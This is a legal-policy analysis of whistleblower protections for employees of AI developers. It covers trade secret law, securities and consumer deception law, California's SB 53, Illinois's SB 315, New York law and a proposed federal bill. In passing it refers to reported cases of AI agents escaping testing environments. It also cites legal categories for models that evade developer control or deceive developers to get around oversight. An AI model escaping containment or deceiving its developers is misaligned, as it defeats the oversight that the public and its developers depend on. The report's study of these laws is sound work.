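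Both sides complained about the wording. *Trade secrets* (February 2016), by the German business groups BDI and BDA, called the protection of informants "unduly strong." According to the European Federation of Journalists, Martin Jefflén, president of Eurocadres, which represents professional and managerial staff, thought that a phrase as general as "general public interest" created a high risk of ending up in court. These complaints are compatible, because a vague exception can worry a company that wants to sue and still fail to reassure an employee. How judges read the wording may depend on whether they treat secrecy or the spread of information as the rule. Sandeen (2020) argues that the spread of information should be the rule and trade secret protection the exception, which would favor a generous reading.

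### Warnings with and without technical proof

An employee can often avoid trade secret law by leaving out the secret. In case A, the employee could say publicly, "I worked on safety testing at this company. I don't believe it can reliably contain its models, and outside experts should inspect its systems." That statement would be of no use to a competitor. The employee could add that OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment in July 2026, which is already public. Naming an unreleased model or the date of a test is riskier, since either could be a secret. A nondisparagement clause or a broad NDA might still forbid the statement under contract law.

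A disclosure with proof would include the environment's design, its weakness, and the log of what the model tried. Any of these could be a trade secret, and some could help an attacker. The employee would have good reason to show this material to a lawyer before anyone else.

As a middle course, the employee could tell an official that the company has a log from the second week of March that shows the problem, and suggest asking for it. This reveals that the log exists but little about its contents. It works best if the official has the power to demand the log and the company hasn't deleted it by then.

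In case B, where a chatbot feature seems to endanger minors, the employee can say more without revealing a secret. Under the Restatement, information that people can readily learn by examining a product on sale isn't a trade secret, so the employee can describe what the feature does and show its replies to an account registered to a 14-year-old. Internal data linking the feature to self-harm may be a trade secret, because a competitor could use them to design its own product.

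In case C, the employee could say that a safety team never got the computing power the company had publicly promised. The company would struggle to explain how a competitor could profit from knowing this. It could much more easily defend a spreadsheet showing how many chips each team used as a trade secret.

If an employee leaves out the proof to keep a trade secret, the company can deny the warning. The warning may also be too general, as Ruth Etzel's was, to count as a report of a "substantial and specific danger," so the employee could lose the protection of a whistleblower law.

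## When is a misleading public claim about AI safety something an employee can report?

An employee may have legal protection for reporting a lie about a danger even without protection for reporting the danger itself. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees who report a suspected violation of law, including laws against deception. The federal trade-secret immunity also covers documents that prove the lie, if the employee sends them in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. For example, if a company tells investors that its weak but lawful testing environment is secure, an employee may well be protected for reporting that statement, but can't count on protection for reporting the weakness, even though much of the evidence is the same.

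An employee can report a misleading claim only if it may have broken a law. No US law broadly forbids companies from misleading the public. Securities law protects investors, consumer law mainly protects customers, and since January 2026 California has banned some false statements about catastrophic AI risks.

### Lies, broken promises, boasts and omissions

A false statement of fact is the easiest kind of misleading claim to challenge. If a company writes that its test computers are not connected to the internet when they are, the statement is deceptive under any of these laws as long as it matters to the people the law protects.

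It is harder to show that a broken promise was deceptive. A company that promises a yearly outside inspection and later cancels it may have meant what it said. The promise was deceptive only if the company didn't intend to keep it or knew that it couldn't. Outsiders can seldom prove that, but an employee who attended the meeting where managers agreed never to hire an inspector has good evidence.

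Courts usually excuse vague boasts, such as "we take safety seriously," because nobody can check them and sensible people don't rely on them. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), a federal appeals court rejected a shareholder lawsuit over Hewlett-Packard's ethics code, even though the chief executive had both promoted the code and violated it. The court considered the code aspirational. Courts would probably treat many AI companies' statements of principle the same way.

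Whether an omission violates the main US securities fraud rule depends on what else the company said. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that the rule covers half-truths but not pure silence. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared pure silence to a child not mentioning that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child saying only that he had dessert.

A possible AI example comes from a lawsuit California filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. Whether the lower number misled anyone depends on whether OpenAI presented it as complete and whether both counts defined an incident the same way. An employee who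 knew how OpenAI chose the 27 could answer both questions.

### Misleading investors

The SEC's Rule 10b-5 forbids materially false or misleading statements in connection with buying or selling securities, including those of private companies. Theranos, a blood-testing startup, never listed its shares, but the SEC charged it in 2018 with raising more than $700 million by exaggerating what its technology could do. In a separate criminal case, a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors but acquitted her of the charges involving patients. Investor fraud law can therefore apply to a false safety claim even when prosecutors can't prove a crime against the people the claim endangered.

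A statement is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the probability of an event that may never happen against its magnitude. This suits AI better than the federal test for a "substantial and specific danger," under which severity doesn't make up for a low likelihood. A one-in-100 chance that a model causes a disaster could easily be material if the disaster would bankrupt the company. But magnitude here means the effect on the investment, so a hazard that would hurt many strangers but cost the company nothing may not be material.

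Two federal laws protect employees who report investor fraud. One, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, covers public companies and the subsidiaries in their consolidated accounts, so it protects US staff at Google and Meta. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended it to employees of a public company's private contractors, which may include outside firms that test AI models. The employee must reasonably believe that the company has committed certain kinds of fraud or broken an SEC rule, and can report it to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. An employee who faces retaliation must complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days.

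The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers stronger protections. It lets employees sue directly in federal court, gives them double back pay and also covers private companies. But it defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty, which owned data centers, had reported suspected securities violations only to senior management before the company fired him. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that he was not a whistleblower under the act.

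Because OpenAI is private, an employee there who tells only a manager that the company has misled investors is usually protected by neither federal law. An employee in California could still use section 1102.5, which covers internal reports of federal violations. To be protected by Dodd-Frank, an employee has to report to the SEC before the company retaliates, even if a manager could have corrected the statement quickly.

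### What changes when an AI company lists its shares

Anthropic went public in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. On October 26, it had filed its registration statement, the document a company must give the SEC before selling shares to the public, but the statement was not yet effective then (Anthropic, 2026). *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive has ruled out a listing this year, calling it an "ill-advised moment" because of the company's safety work.

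Sarbanes-Oxley now protects Anthropic's employees. An employee who tells a manager that the company misled investors can rely on it today, but probably couldn't have in September.

When a company lists its shares, its employees also have more statements to compare with what they know. A public company must describe its main risks in its registration statement and update them in later reports. If the registration statement leaves out a material fact that the law requires, the company can be liable to investors even if it didn't mean to mislead them. A public company can therefore break the law by omitting a fact that a private company could lawfully leave out.

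A company can also mislead investors by describing a problem as hypothetical after it has happened. In 2018, Google discovered that a bug in its Google+ social network had exposed users' private data for about three years. Its parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors that such problems could happen, but its next two quarterly reports announced no material change in its risks. In *In re Alphabet Securities Litigation* (2021), a federal appeals court let investors sue over those reports, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. By the same reasoning, an AI company that warns investors its agents "may" escape from testing should also disclose any escapes that have already happened.

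The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's filing plays down the danger "quite a lot" and mentions existential risk only briefly. An employee who agrees probably has nothing to report, because a reassuring tone isn't a false statement. But an employee who knows of a serious incident that contradicts a sentence in the filing may have a strong case.

### Misleading consumers

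The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect which products they buy or how they use them. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

The FTC has long used this power to enforce promises that no law required a company to make. In 2014, for example, it accused Snapchat of deceiving users by telling them their messages would disappear, even though recipients had several ways to save them. Snapchat settled. A chatbot company that advertises a safeguard for teenagers and then switches it off could face the same charge.

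Like the Supreme Court, the FTC distinguishes half-truths from silence. *International Harvester* (1984) concerned a company that had known for years that hot fuel could spray out of its tractors. The accidents had killed at least one person. The FTC held that the company's failure to warn farmers adequately wasn't deceptive. But it found the failure unfair, because it caused serious harm that the farmers couldn't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed. The employee in case B, who thinks a chatbot feature endangers minors, might therefore suspect a violation even if the company has said nothing about the feature.

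The FTC is investigating both Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported on October 15, 2026, that the agency had confirmed the subpoenas, which concern possible consumer protection violations and reportedly seek documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Curi's (2026) *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reported that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on October 26, the day the company filed its registration statement. The investigation shows that the FTC thinks its power may extend to AI safety, but it doesn't show that either company broke the law.

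The FTC Act doesn't protect employees who help with such an investigation. California's section 1102.5 does, because it covers testimony to a public body as well as reports of federal violations. New York's section 740 gives similar protection. An employee in a state without a general whistleblower law could give the FTC decisive evidence and have no clear claim if the company fired them for it.

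States have their own consumer laws. California is suing OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which concerns the July attack on Hugging Face, alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, while failing to follow its own internal policies. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI has published since the attack (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

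The lawsuit may help the employee in case A, who thinks a testing environment is too weak to contain a model. California argues that OpenAI's risky testing is a public nuisance, whatever the company said about it. If the court agrees, some weak testing environments were never lawful. Even before a ruling, the employee can cite the complaint as a reason to suspect a violation. Such a reason was much harder to find before November.

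### California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk

California's AI safety law, SB 53, forbids some false statements even if they never reach an investor or a customer. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer may not say anything "materially false or misleading" about the catastrophic risks its models pose or how it manages them. A frontier developer is a company that trains models using more than 10^26 computing operations. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in one of several listed ways, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage.

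A second ban in SB 53 applies only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow it.

Suppose a developer's spokesperson tells a reporter that the company's new model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, although internal tests found that it can. Before 2026, an employee who wanted to report this would have had to argue that the statement misled investors or customers. Now the statement probably violates SB 53. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that any employee can report such a violation, whereas SB 53's separate protection for reporting catastrophic risks covers only staff responsible for certain safety work. A press officer who helped write the statement could therefore report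 the statement to the attorney general under section 1102.5, but would have no protection for giving the test results to the reporter.

Neither ban applies if the company spoke in good faith and had reasonable grounds for the statement at the time. The company has to meet both conditions, so an executive who sincerely but carelessly repeats a false claim isn't excused. An employee may not know what the executive believed, but section 1102.5 requires only reasonable cause to believe the law was broken. A record showing that the executive received the test results a week before making the claim should usually be enough.

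This exception doesn't cover statements that become false later. If a company reasonably says in March that its testing environment is secure and then finds a serious flaw in April, the March statement was lawful. The bans don't expressly require the company to correct it, but repeating the claim in May would probably violate them.

The second ban covers only large developers, but the first also applies to a smaller frontier developer that falsely says it completed every test in its framework, if the claim misleads people about how the company manages catastrophic risk. The state can't fine the smaller developer under SB 53, since the law's penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large ones. But an employee who reported the claim would still be reporting a violation, so section 1102.5 would protect the report.

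SB 53 doesn't define "materially." A court could adapt the investor test by asking whether the truth would matter to a reasonable member of the public, or to an official deciding whether to intervene. Until a court settles the meaning, an employee is probably safer reporting a false test result than a slightly flattering summary.

New York and Illinois have passed similar bans, both with a good-faith exception. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, in July 2026, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini compares the two bans with California's in its account of that law. Penalties in Illinois follow the structure of New York's RAISE Act and can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both bans are due to take effect on January 1, 2027, although Illinois won't require large developers to have a framework until 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois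 Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

New York and Illinois already protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger, so employees there need the bans less than Californians do. The bans will still help those who worry about distant risks, because a false statement about next year's models is a violation as soon as the company makes it, even though a warning about those models may be too speculative to count as a specific danger.

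### Case C under each law

In case C, a company has publicly promised a safety team 20% of its computing power and quietly failed to deliver it. The employee's best evidence under any of these laws would be a record showing the company never planned to keep the promise. The real OpenAI pledge is ambiguous on this point. One of Kahn's sources said the company never settled how to calculate the 20%, which could mean that nobody intended to provide it or that nobody had worked out the details.

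Under securities law, the employee would also have to explain why the promise mattered to investors. A fifth of the company's computing power is worth a lot of money, but an investor who cares only about profit might prefer that the company use it for products. The argument is stronger if the company raised money partly on its reputation for safety, or later told investors that the team had received its share when it hadn't. That false statement about the past would be easier to prove than a broken promise.

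Consumer law applies less well, since few people choose a chatbot based on how a company divides its computing power among research teams. A business customer that asked about the pledge before signing a contract would be a better example.

SB 53 fits best, but it was passed too late to cover OpenAI's original pledge. If a frontier developer made the same promise today without intending to keep it, the promise would probably count as a misleading statement about managing catastrophic risk, because OpenAI presented its pledge as a way to keep superintelligent AI under control. The company could reply that the research concerned future systems, not the models the law covers. If a large developer wrote the 20% pledge into its published framework, an employee wouldn't have to prove intent, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks.

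### Claims that remain outside these laws

The most important gap concerns promises that a company makes sincerely and later abandons. If the 20% was a real plan in July and the company dropped it in December because of competition, it deceived nobody in July. The company may be able to stay silent about the change unless the promise was in its framework or it had a duty to update investors. The public would then go on believing in a safeguard that no longer exists, and an employee who revealed this might have no violation to report.

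Vague assurances also remain lawful, even when they are far from what staff see at work. An employee can report the claim "we tested this model for 30 days" if the testing took five, but has little basis for reporting "we would never rush a release."

The bans on false statements about catastrophic risk do not cover false claims about smaller harms, such as those from a chatbot that might injure hundreds of teenagers, but not in one incident. Consumer law covers claims made to sell the chatbot, but may not cover the same claims in a speech opposing a child-safety bill. The speech could do more damage than an advertisement if it persuaded legislators to leave a dangerous feature legal.

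## What do the new state AI laws protect?

Unlike section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's SB 53 protects some employees of AI companies who report a danger even when no law has been broken. But the employee must have a safety-related job, and the danger must meet a high threshold. Illinois has copied most of these rules in a law that takes effect in January 2027. New York's AI law leaves whistleblowing to the state's general labor law. In Illinois and New York, the older general laws protect more reports of danger than SB 53 does.

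### Two tiers of protection in SB 53

SB 53's whistleblower rules begin at section 1107 of the Labor Code. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, any employee may report a violation of law, but only "covered employees" are protected when they report a danger that involves no violation.

Employees already had the right to report violations under section 1102.5. SB 53 made that right more useful by giving companies new duties whose violation employees can report. For example, a large frontier developer must follow its own published safety framework, and every frontier developer must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. A receptionist who learns that the company has done neither can report both failures. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* has the clause that preserves this right for employees outside the covered group.

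But the company writes the framework, so it largely decides what counts as a violation. It can drop a testing rule if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. After that, skipping the test may no longer be a violation.

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." These incidents include losing control of a model, if this kills or injures someone, and the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), if it leads to injury or property damage. LawAI points out that the definition could cover anyone who works on information security, since they help prevent theft. A court could also read it as covering only the safety team, or only the team members who work on catastrophic risks. Employees may have to decide whether to speak without knowing which reading a court would choose.

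LawAI sees one advantage in the limit because people who work on these risks are likely to make better-informed reports. But a product engineer may be the first to notice a model doing something alarming. That engineer can tell a colleague on the safety team, who would be protected when passing the warning on, but the engineer may not be protected.

SB 53 doesn't protect contractors, although AI companies often hire them for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period could argue in court that they are really an employee.

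### When a danger is big enough

A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. The danger must also result from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

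- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a covered employee finds that a new model will give users step-by-step instructions for making a nerve agent, and thinks an attack could kill 40 people and seriously injure no one else. SB 53 doesn't protect a report of this danger, because the expected harm is below the law's threshold. The threshold seems to count deaths and serious injuries together, so an attack that killed 40 people would meet it only if it also seriously injured at least 11 others.

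Employees don't have to predict exactly how many people an attack would hurt. If a sensible person with the same facts could think that 60 people might be hurt, the report should qualify even if experts later estimate 40. An attack that would probably kill 40 but could well kill 400 should qualify too, because the definition concerns a material risk, not the most likely outcome. Still, LawAI worries that the 50-death threshold is so high and so hard to calculate that it will deter people from reporting. It calls the threshold unprecedented and notes that New York's general law covers significant harm to even one person.

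Now suppose the model would help 20 poisoners over a year, and each would kill 10 people. This isn't a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because no single incident kills more than 50 people. It would be if one poisoner killed all 200 on a subway. SB 53 doesn't define "incident." If one escaped model attacked 20 hospitals in a night, an employee could reasonably call that a single incident, but couldn't reasonably say the same of poisonings by 20 people who had never met.

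LawAI notes that the definition leaves out cyberattacks of any size that a human directs the model to commit. Even an attack that kills 200 people may therefore not count.

A high threshold makes some sense for SB 53's other rules, since companies have to spend money to assess and manage catastrophic risks, but it makes less sense for the whistleblower protections, which a company can follow simply by not retaliating.

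### The ban on contracts that prevent disclosure

A frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making one of these reports. Because the ban includes enforcement, it should apply to an NDA that the employee signed before 2026. A second clause forbids a developer to "enter into" a contract that would prevent a covered employee from reporting a violation under section 1102.5. This clause does not mention enforcement, so it may not affect older contracts. Neither clause helps other employees, who would have to argue, as the bank auditor Charles Erhart did, that enforcing the contract would violate public policy.

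The report must go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The employee's contract can still stop them from telling a reporter about a danger that breaks no law.

It is also unclear whether the ban protects people who have left. Section 1107.1 refers to a "covered employee" and doesn't mention former employees. A company that wanted to use an exit agreement like OpenAI's from 2024 could argue that the ban stops applying when the job ends. The employee could reply that a ban on enforcing contracts would do little if a company could avoid it by firing someone.

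Covered employees have an advantage when their evidence contains trade secrets. The text of section 1102.5 on FindLaw has an exception for trade secrets, but section 1107.1 has none. The company might still sue under federal trade secret law, because federal immunity covers only reports of suspected violations and a state can't change that. The employee could argue that the lawsuit is illegal retaliation, but the federal claim might survive a state ban on retaliation.

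SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal agency. This could leave staff on military or intelligence projects with less protection than their colleagues.

### Anonymous reports inside the company

Large frontier developers must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. Each month, the company must update the employee who made the report on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. It may withhold them from an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing, but the clause doesn't require it to.

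This process gives covered employees an anonymous way to reach the board, which is part of what the Right to Warn letter had asked for. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) calls the secure internal channel a step forward, as well as the requirement to tell employees about their rights. A company can meet that requirement with a workplace notice or a yearly written notice.

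LawAI found that, as worded, the law requires only a good-faith belief for an employee to use the anonymous channel, but reasonable cause for protection from retaliation. Someone who honestly but carelessly misreads a test result can therefore use the channel, but the company may be free to fire them if it works out who they are, which may not be hard if only three people saw the result.

### What an employee can win

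A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Suppose a developer fires an engineer after the engineer reports a danger to the attorney general. The engineer has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the firing. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the engineer anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. If the engineer wins, the judge may order the developer to pay the engineer's legal fees.

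The engineer can also ask for a temporary injunction, such as an order to restore the job while the lawsuit continues. The judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and must consider the "chilling effect" on other covered employees. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. An injunction could spare the engineer a wait like that of Teresa Chambers, the Park Police chief, who waited more than six years to be reinstated.

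The financial penalty for retaliation is much weaker. SB 53's fines of up to $1 million cover failures such as not publishing a framework or not reporting an incident, but they don't cover retaliation. According to LawAI, the penalty for retaliation is up to $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much about every 11 minutes. A large award of damages would deter a company more.

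Even the $10,000 penalty may not apply when someone reports a lawful danger, because section 1102.5 limits it to violations "of this section." Another part of the Labor Code, section 98.6, may apply instead. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*, section 98.6 protects employees who exercise any right under the code and has its own penalty of up to $10,000. It also presumes retaliation if the employer punishes an employee within 90 days of the employee exercising a right, unless the employer proves otherwise. The engineer fired after three weeks could probably use section 98.6.

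### Cases A and B under SB 53

The employee in case A, who thinks a testing environment is too weak to contain a model, probably counts as a covered employee if they work on safety testing. SB 53 also lists evading the developer's control as one way a model can create a catastrophic risk. The employee would have more trouble showing that the harm would be large enough, since a break-in like the one at Hugging Face may injure nobody. They would need something like test results showing that the model can shut down hospital equipment. A $2 billion fall in the victim's share price wouldn't help, because the law doesn't count a loss in the value of equity as property damage.

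The employee may find it easier to report a violation of the developer's framework. A large developer's framework must describe how the company handles catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If the company promises in its framework to keep test computers off the internet and this environment is online, the company is breaking the law. The employee can then report the violation without estimating how many people might die, and doesn't have to be a covered employee.

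If the framework contains nothing that specific, there may be no violation to report even after a model escapes. An escape that injures nobody usually isn't a critical safety incident, so the developer may not have to report it to the state. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception.

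SB 53 barely protects the employee in case B, who thinks a lawful chatbot feature endangers minors. Even if the feature contributed to hundreds of suicides, they would happen one at a time, and the chatbot probably would not have done anything on the list. The employee still needs a violation of some other law, such as New York's ban on certain chatbot features.

### How the bill narrowed

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing a stricter AI bill in 2024, recommended that lawmakers consider protecting more than reports of illegal conduct. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of that bill, quotes the report's example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy. Such a release could pose a clear risk without breaking any law. The report suggested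 drawing on the idea of "good faith" reporting from fields such as cybersecurity.

LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on an earlier draft, suggested using the federal Whistleblower Protection Act's "substantial and specific danger" standard. SB 53 uses nearly the same phrase but also requires a catastrophic risk, which excludes most of the dangers the federal standard would cover. SB 53 handles the report's own example differently, by making it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own framework.

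SB 53 was mainly a whistleblower bill when the Senate passed it on May 28, 2025, as Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) describes. The draft of March 27, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), protected all of a developer's employees, its corporate officers, and any contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risks. It required every developer it covered to have an anonymous reporting channel. It included cyberattacks that a person directed, and had no single-incident rule.

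But the March draft set the threshold at more than 100 people. It would have counted the 20 poisonings, which kill 200 people in total, but not a single attack that killed 60. The draft also restricted only a developer's rules and policies, not its contracts. The final law improves on the draft by lowering the threshold and covering contracts, but it is worse in most other respects.

Contractors lost their protection very late in the legislative process. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the September 2 version, describes protections for "employees and contractors." Amendments on September 5 removed contractors, and the Assembly committee lists this among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. The committee acknowledged that the change would leave outside red-teamers and auditors unprotected.

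The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still objected that the bill rewrote whistleblower law "for just one industry." They wanted to protect only reports of illegal conduct, because researchers working on something new may disagree about what is risky. They also argued that existing laws were enough, and cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as a law that protects reports of substantial and specific dangers. That is wrong, because the act's whistleblower protection concerns fraud against investors. Their complaint about singling out one industry is more reasonable, but California could answer it by amending section 1102.5 to protect reports of danger in every industry, as New York and Illinois have done in their general laws.

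### Illinois's SB 315

OpenAI and Anthropic both approved of Illinois's SB 315, which became law on July 6, 2026, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. The House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). The whistleblower rules, in section 20 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, use much of the same wording as California's.

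| | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report a lawful danger under the act | Covered employees | Covered employees |
| Size of the danger | Over 50 people or $1 billion, in one incident | The same |
| Models that can create the danger | Any foundation model from a frontier developer | Only models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Government recipients | Attorney general, federal authorities | The same, plus the state emergency agency |
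| Other reports that contracts may not prevent | Violations of law | Violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers |
| Anonymous channel at large developers | Yes, with monthly updates | Yes, with monthly updates |
| Employee lawsuits under the act itself | Yes | No |
| Rules on burden of proof, injunctions and legal fees | Yes | None in the act itself |

Both states forbid contracts that would stop a covered employee from making a report that the state's general whistleblower law protects. The contract rules differ because California's general law covers only reports of violations, whereas the Illinois General Assembly's *Whistleblower Act* also covers reports of substantial and specific dangers. A developer in California, but not in Illinois, can therefore make a covered employee sign an NDA that prevents a report to the government about 40 possible deaths or about a chatbot feature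 that endangers minors.

SB 315 creates no private right of action, so employees can't sue a company simply for breaking it. But the Whistleblower Act still lets them sue over retaliation for a report to a government agency or a supervisor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867* strengthened the Whistleblower Act's remedies in January 2025. An employee who wins can get their job back, back pay with 9% interest, up to $10,000 in liquidated damages (which don't require proof of a loss), legal fees and a $10,000 penalty. Retaliation is also a misdemeanor.

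An employee can't use the Whistleblower Act to make a company set up the anonymous channel. SB 315's fines don't cover that failure either, so it is hard to see who would enforce the duty. In California, an employee could at least try suing, because SB 53 provides legal fees to an employee who successfully sues over any violation of its whistleblower section.

SB 315 also adds a sentence to the Whistleblower Act that forbids retaliation for "disclosing or threatening to disclose in good faith any violation" of the new AI law. The act's main protections specify who may receive a report, but this sentence doesn't, so an employee could argue that it covers telling a newspaper. But it refers to a violation, not a belief in one, so a court might require an actual violation, as New York's highest court once did under that state's old law. An employee who isn't sure the law was broken would be safer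 going to a government agency.

Another clause in SB 315 appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests if they were "made under Section 30," but the whistleblower rules are in section 20, and section 30 doesn't deal with employee reports. A court would probably correct this, but an amendment might reassure employees who are nervous about reporting.

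For most employees in Illinois, the older act matters more than SB 315. It has no minimum number of deaths and no single-incident rule, and it doesn't require the employee to have a safety-related job. It covers both the 40-death danger and the 200 deaths in separate events, as long as the employee can describe the danger specifically. It probably covers case B too. Its definition of "employee" includes some contractors, such as a red-teamer who works under the company's direction. SB 315 mainly adds the contract ban, the notices and the anonymous channel.

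### New York's RAISE Act

New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower section in its final version, so it doesn't require an anonymous reporting channel or restrict what a company can put in an NDA. A California Assembly committee described the act as protecting employees and contractors, with a $10,000 penalty per violation, but it linked to an earlier version of the bill.

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law still protects employees who report a danger. It covers many contractors and has no threshold like SB 53's. A red-teamer on contract in New York can therefore be protected for reporting a danger to 40 people, whereas SB 53 would not protect one in San Francisco who reported a danger to 40,000. The RAISE Act still helps whistleblowers indirectly, because section 740 also protects employees who report violations of the Act.

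### Which companies the laws cover, and their use so far

SB 53 and SB 315 apply only to companies above the computing threshold. In January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. Companies often don't disclose how much computing they use, so the list may have been incomplete even then.

The list is very probably too short now. The computing total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training, and a company qualifies as soon as it starts training a large enough model. Anthropic told California legislators in 2025 that SB 53 would govern systems "built by frontier AI developers like Anthropic." Google and Meta probably qualify too, and both easily exceed the revenue threshold for large developers. An employee at a smaller company may not know whether its models are over the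 computing threshold, and therefore whether SB 53 applies.

There is little public evidence yet of how employees have used SB 53. California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the company's testing and public statements, not the treatment of a whistleblower. Covered employees' reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the attorney general's first annual summary of them isn't due until January 2027. The summary will contain only anonymous, combined information about reports the attorney general has reviewed, so it won't count warnings that employees gave only to their companies.

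## What would the proposed federal laws change?

The main federal proposal, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would protect people in every state who report a serious AI danger to the government or to their managers, even if the danger breaks no law. A newer House bill on AI safety has no whistleblower protections, and it would override some of the state rules whose violation employees can now report. Neither bill had become law by late August 2026, and both will expire if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends on January 3, 2027.

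### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act covers

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the bill as S. 1792 on May 15, 2025, and the Senate sent it to its labor committee. Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced a companion bill, H.R. 3460, in the House.

S. 1792 protects reports of an "AI violation," which it defines in two parts. The first is any violation of federal law related to developing, deploying or using AI. This part would close two gaps that older federal laws leave when a company deceives people about its AI, by protecting employees of private companies who report investor fraud only to a manager and employees who report that a company has deceived consumers. In case C, where a company quietly breaks a public safety promise, the first part would probably help the employee more than the second, because an underfunded research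 team isn't a specific danger.

The second part covers any "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. No law has to forbid the danger, and there is no minimum number of deaths. An employee could report that a model would help someone poison 40 people, which is too few deaths to meet the threshold in California's SB 53.

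The U.S. Senate bill has a separate category for an "AI security vulnerability," a lapse in security that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. An employee can report one without showing that the theft would endanger anyone or that the company responded badly. For example, an engineer can report that outsiders are able to download a leading model's weights.

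This category would only partly help the employee in case A, who thinks a testing environment is too weak to contain a model. The definition concerns people getting hold of the model, while this employee fears that the model will get out. But a hole in a network may also let intruders in, and an employee with evidence of that would do well to mention it.

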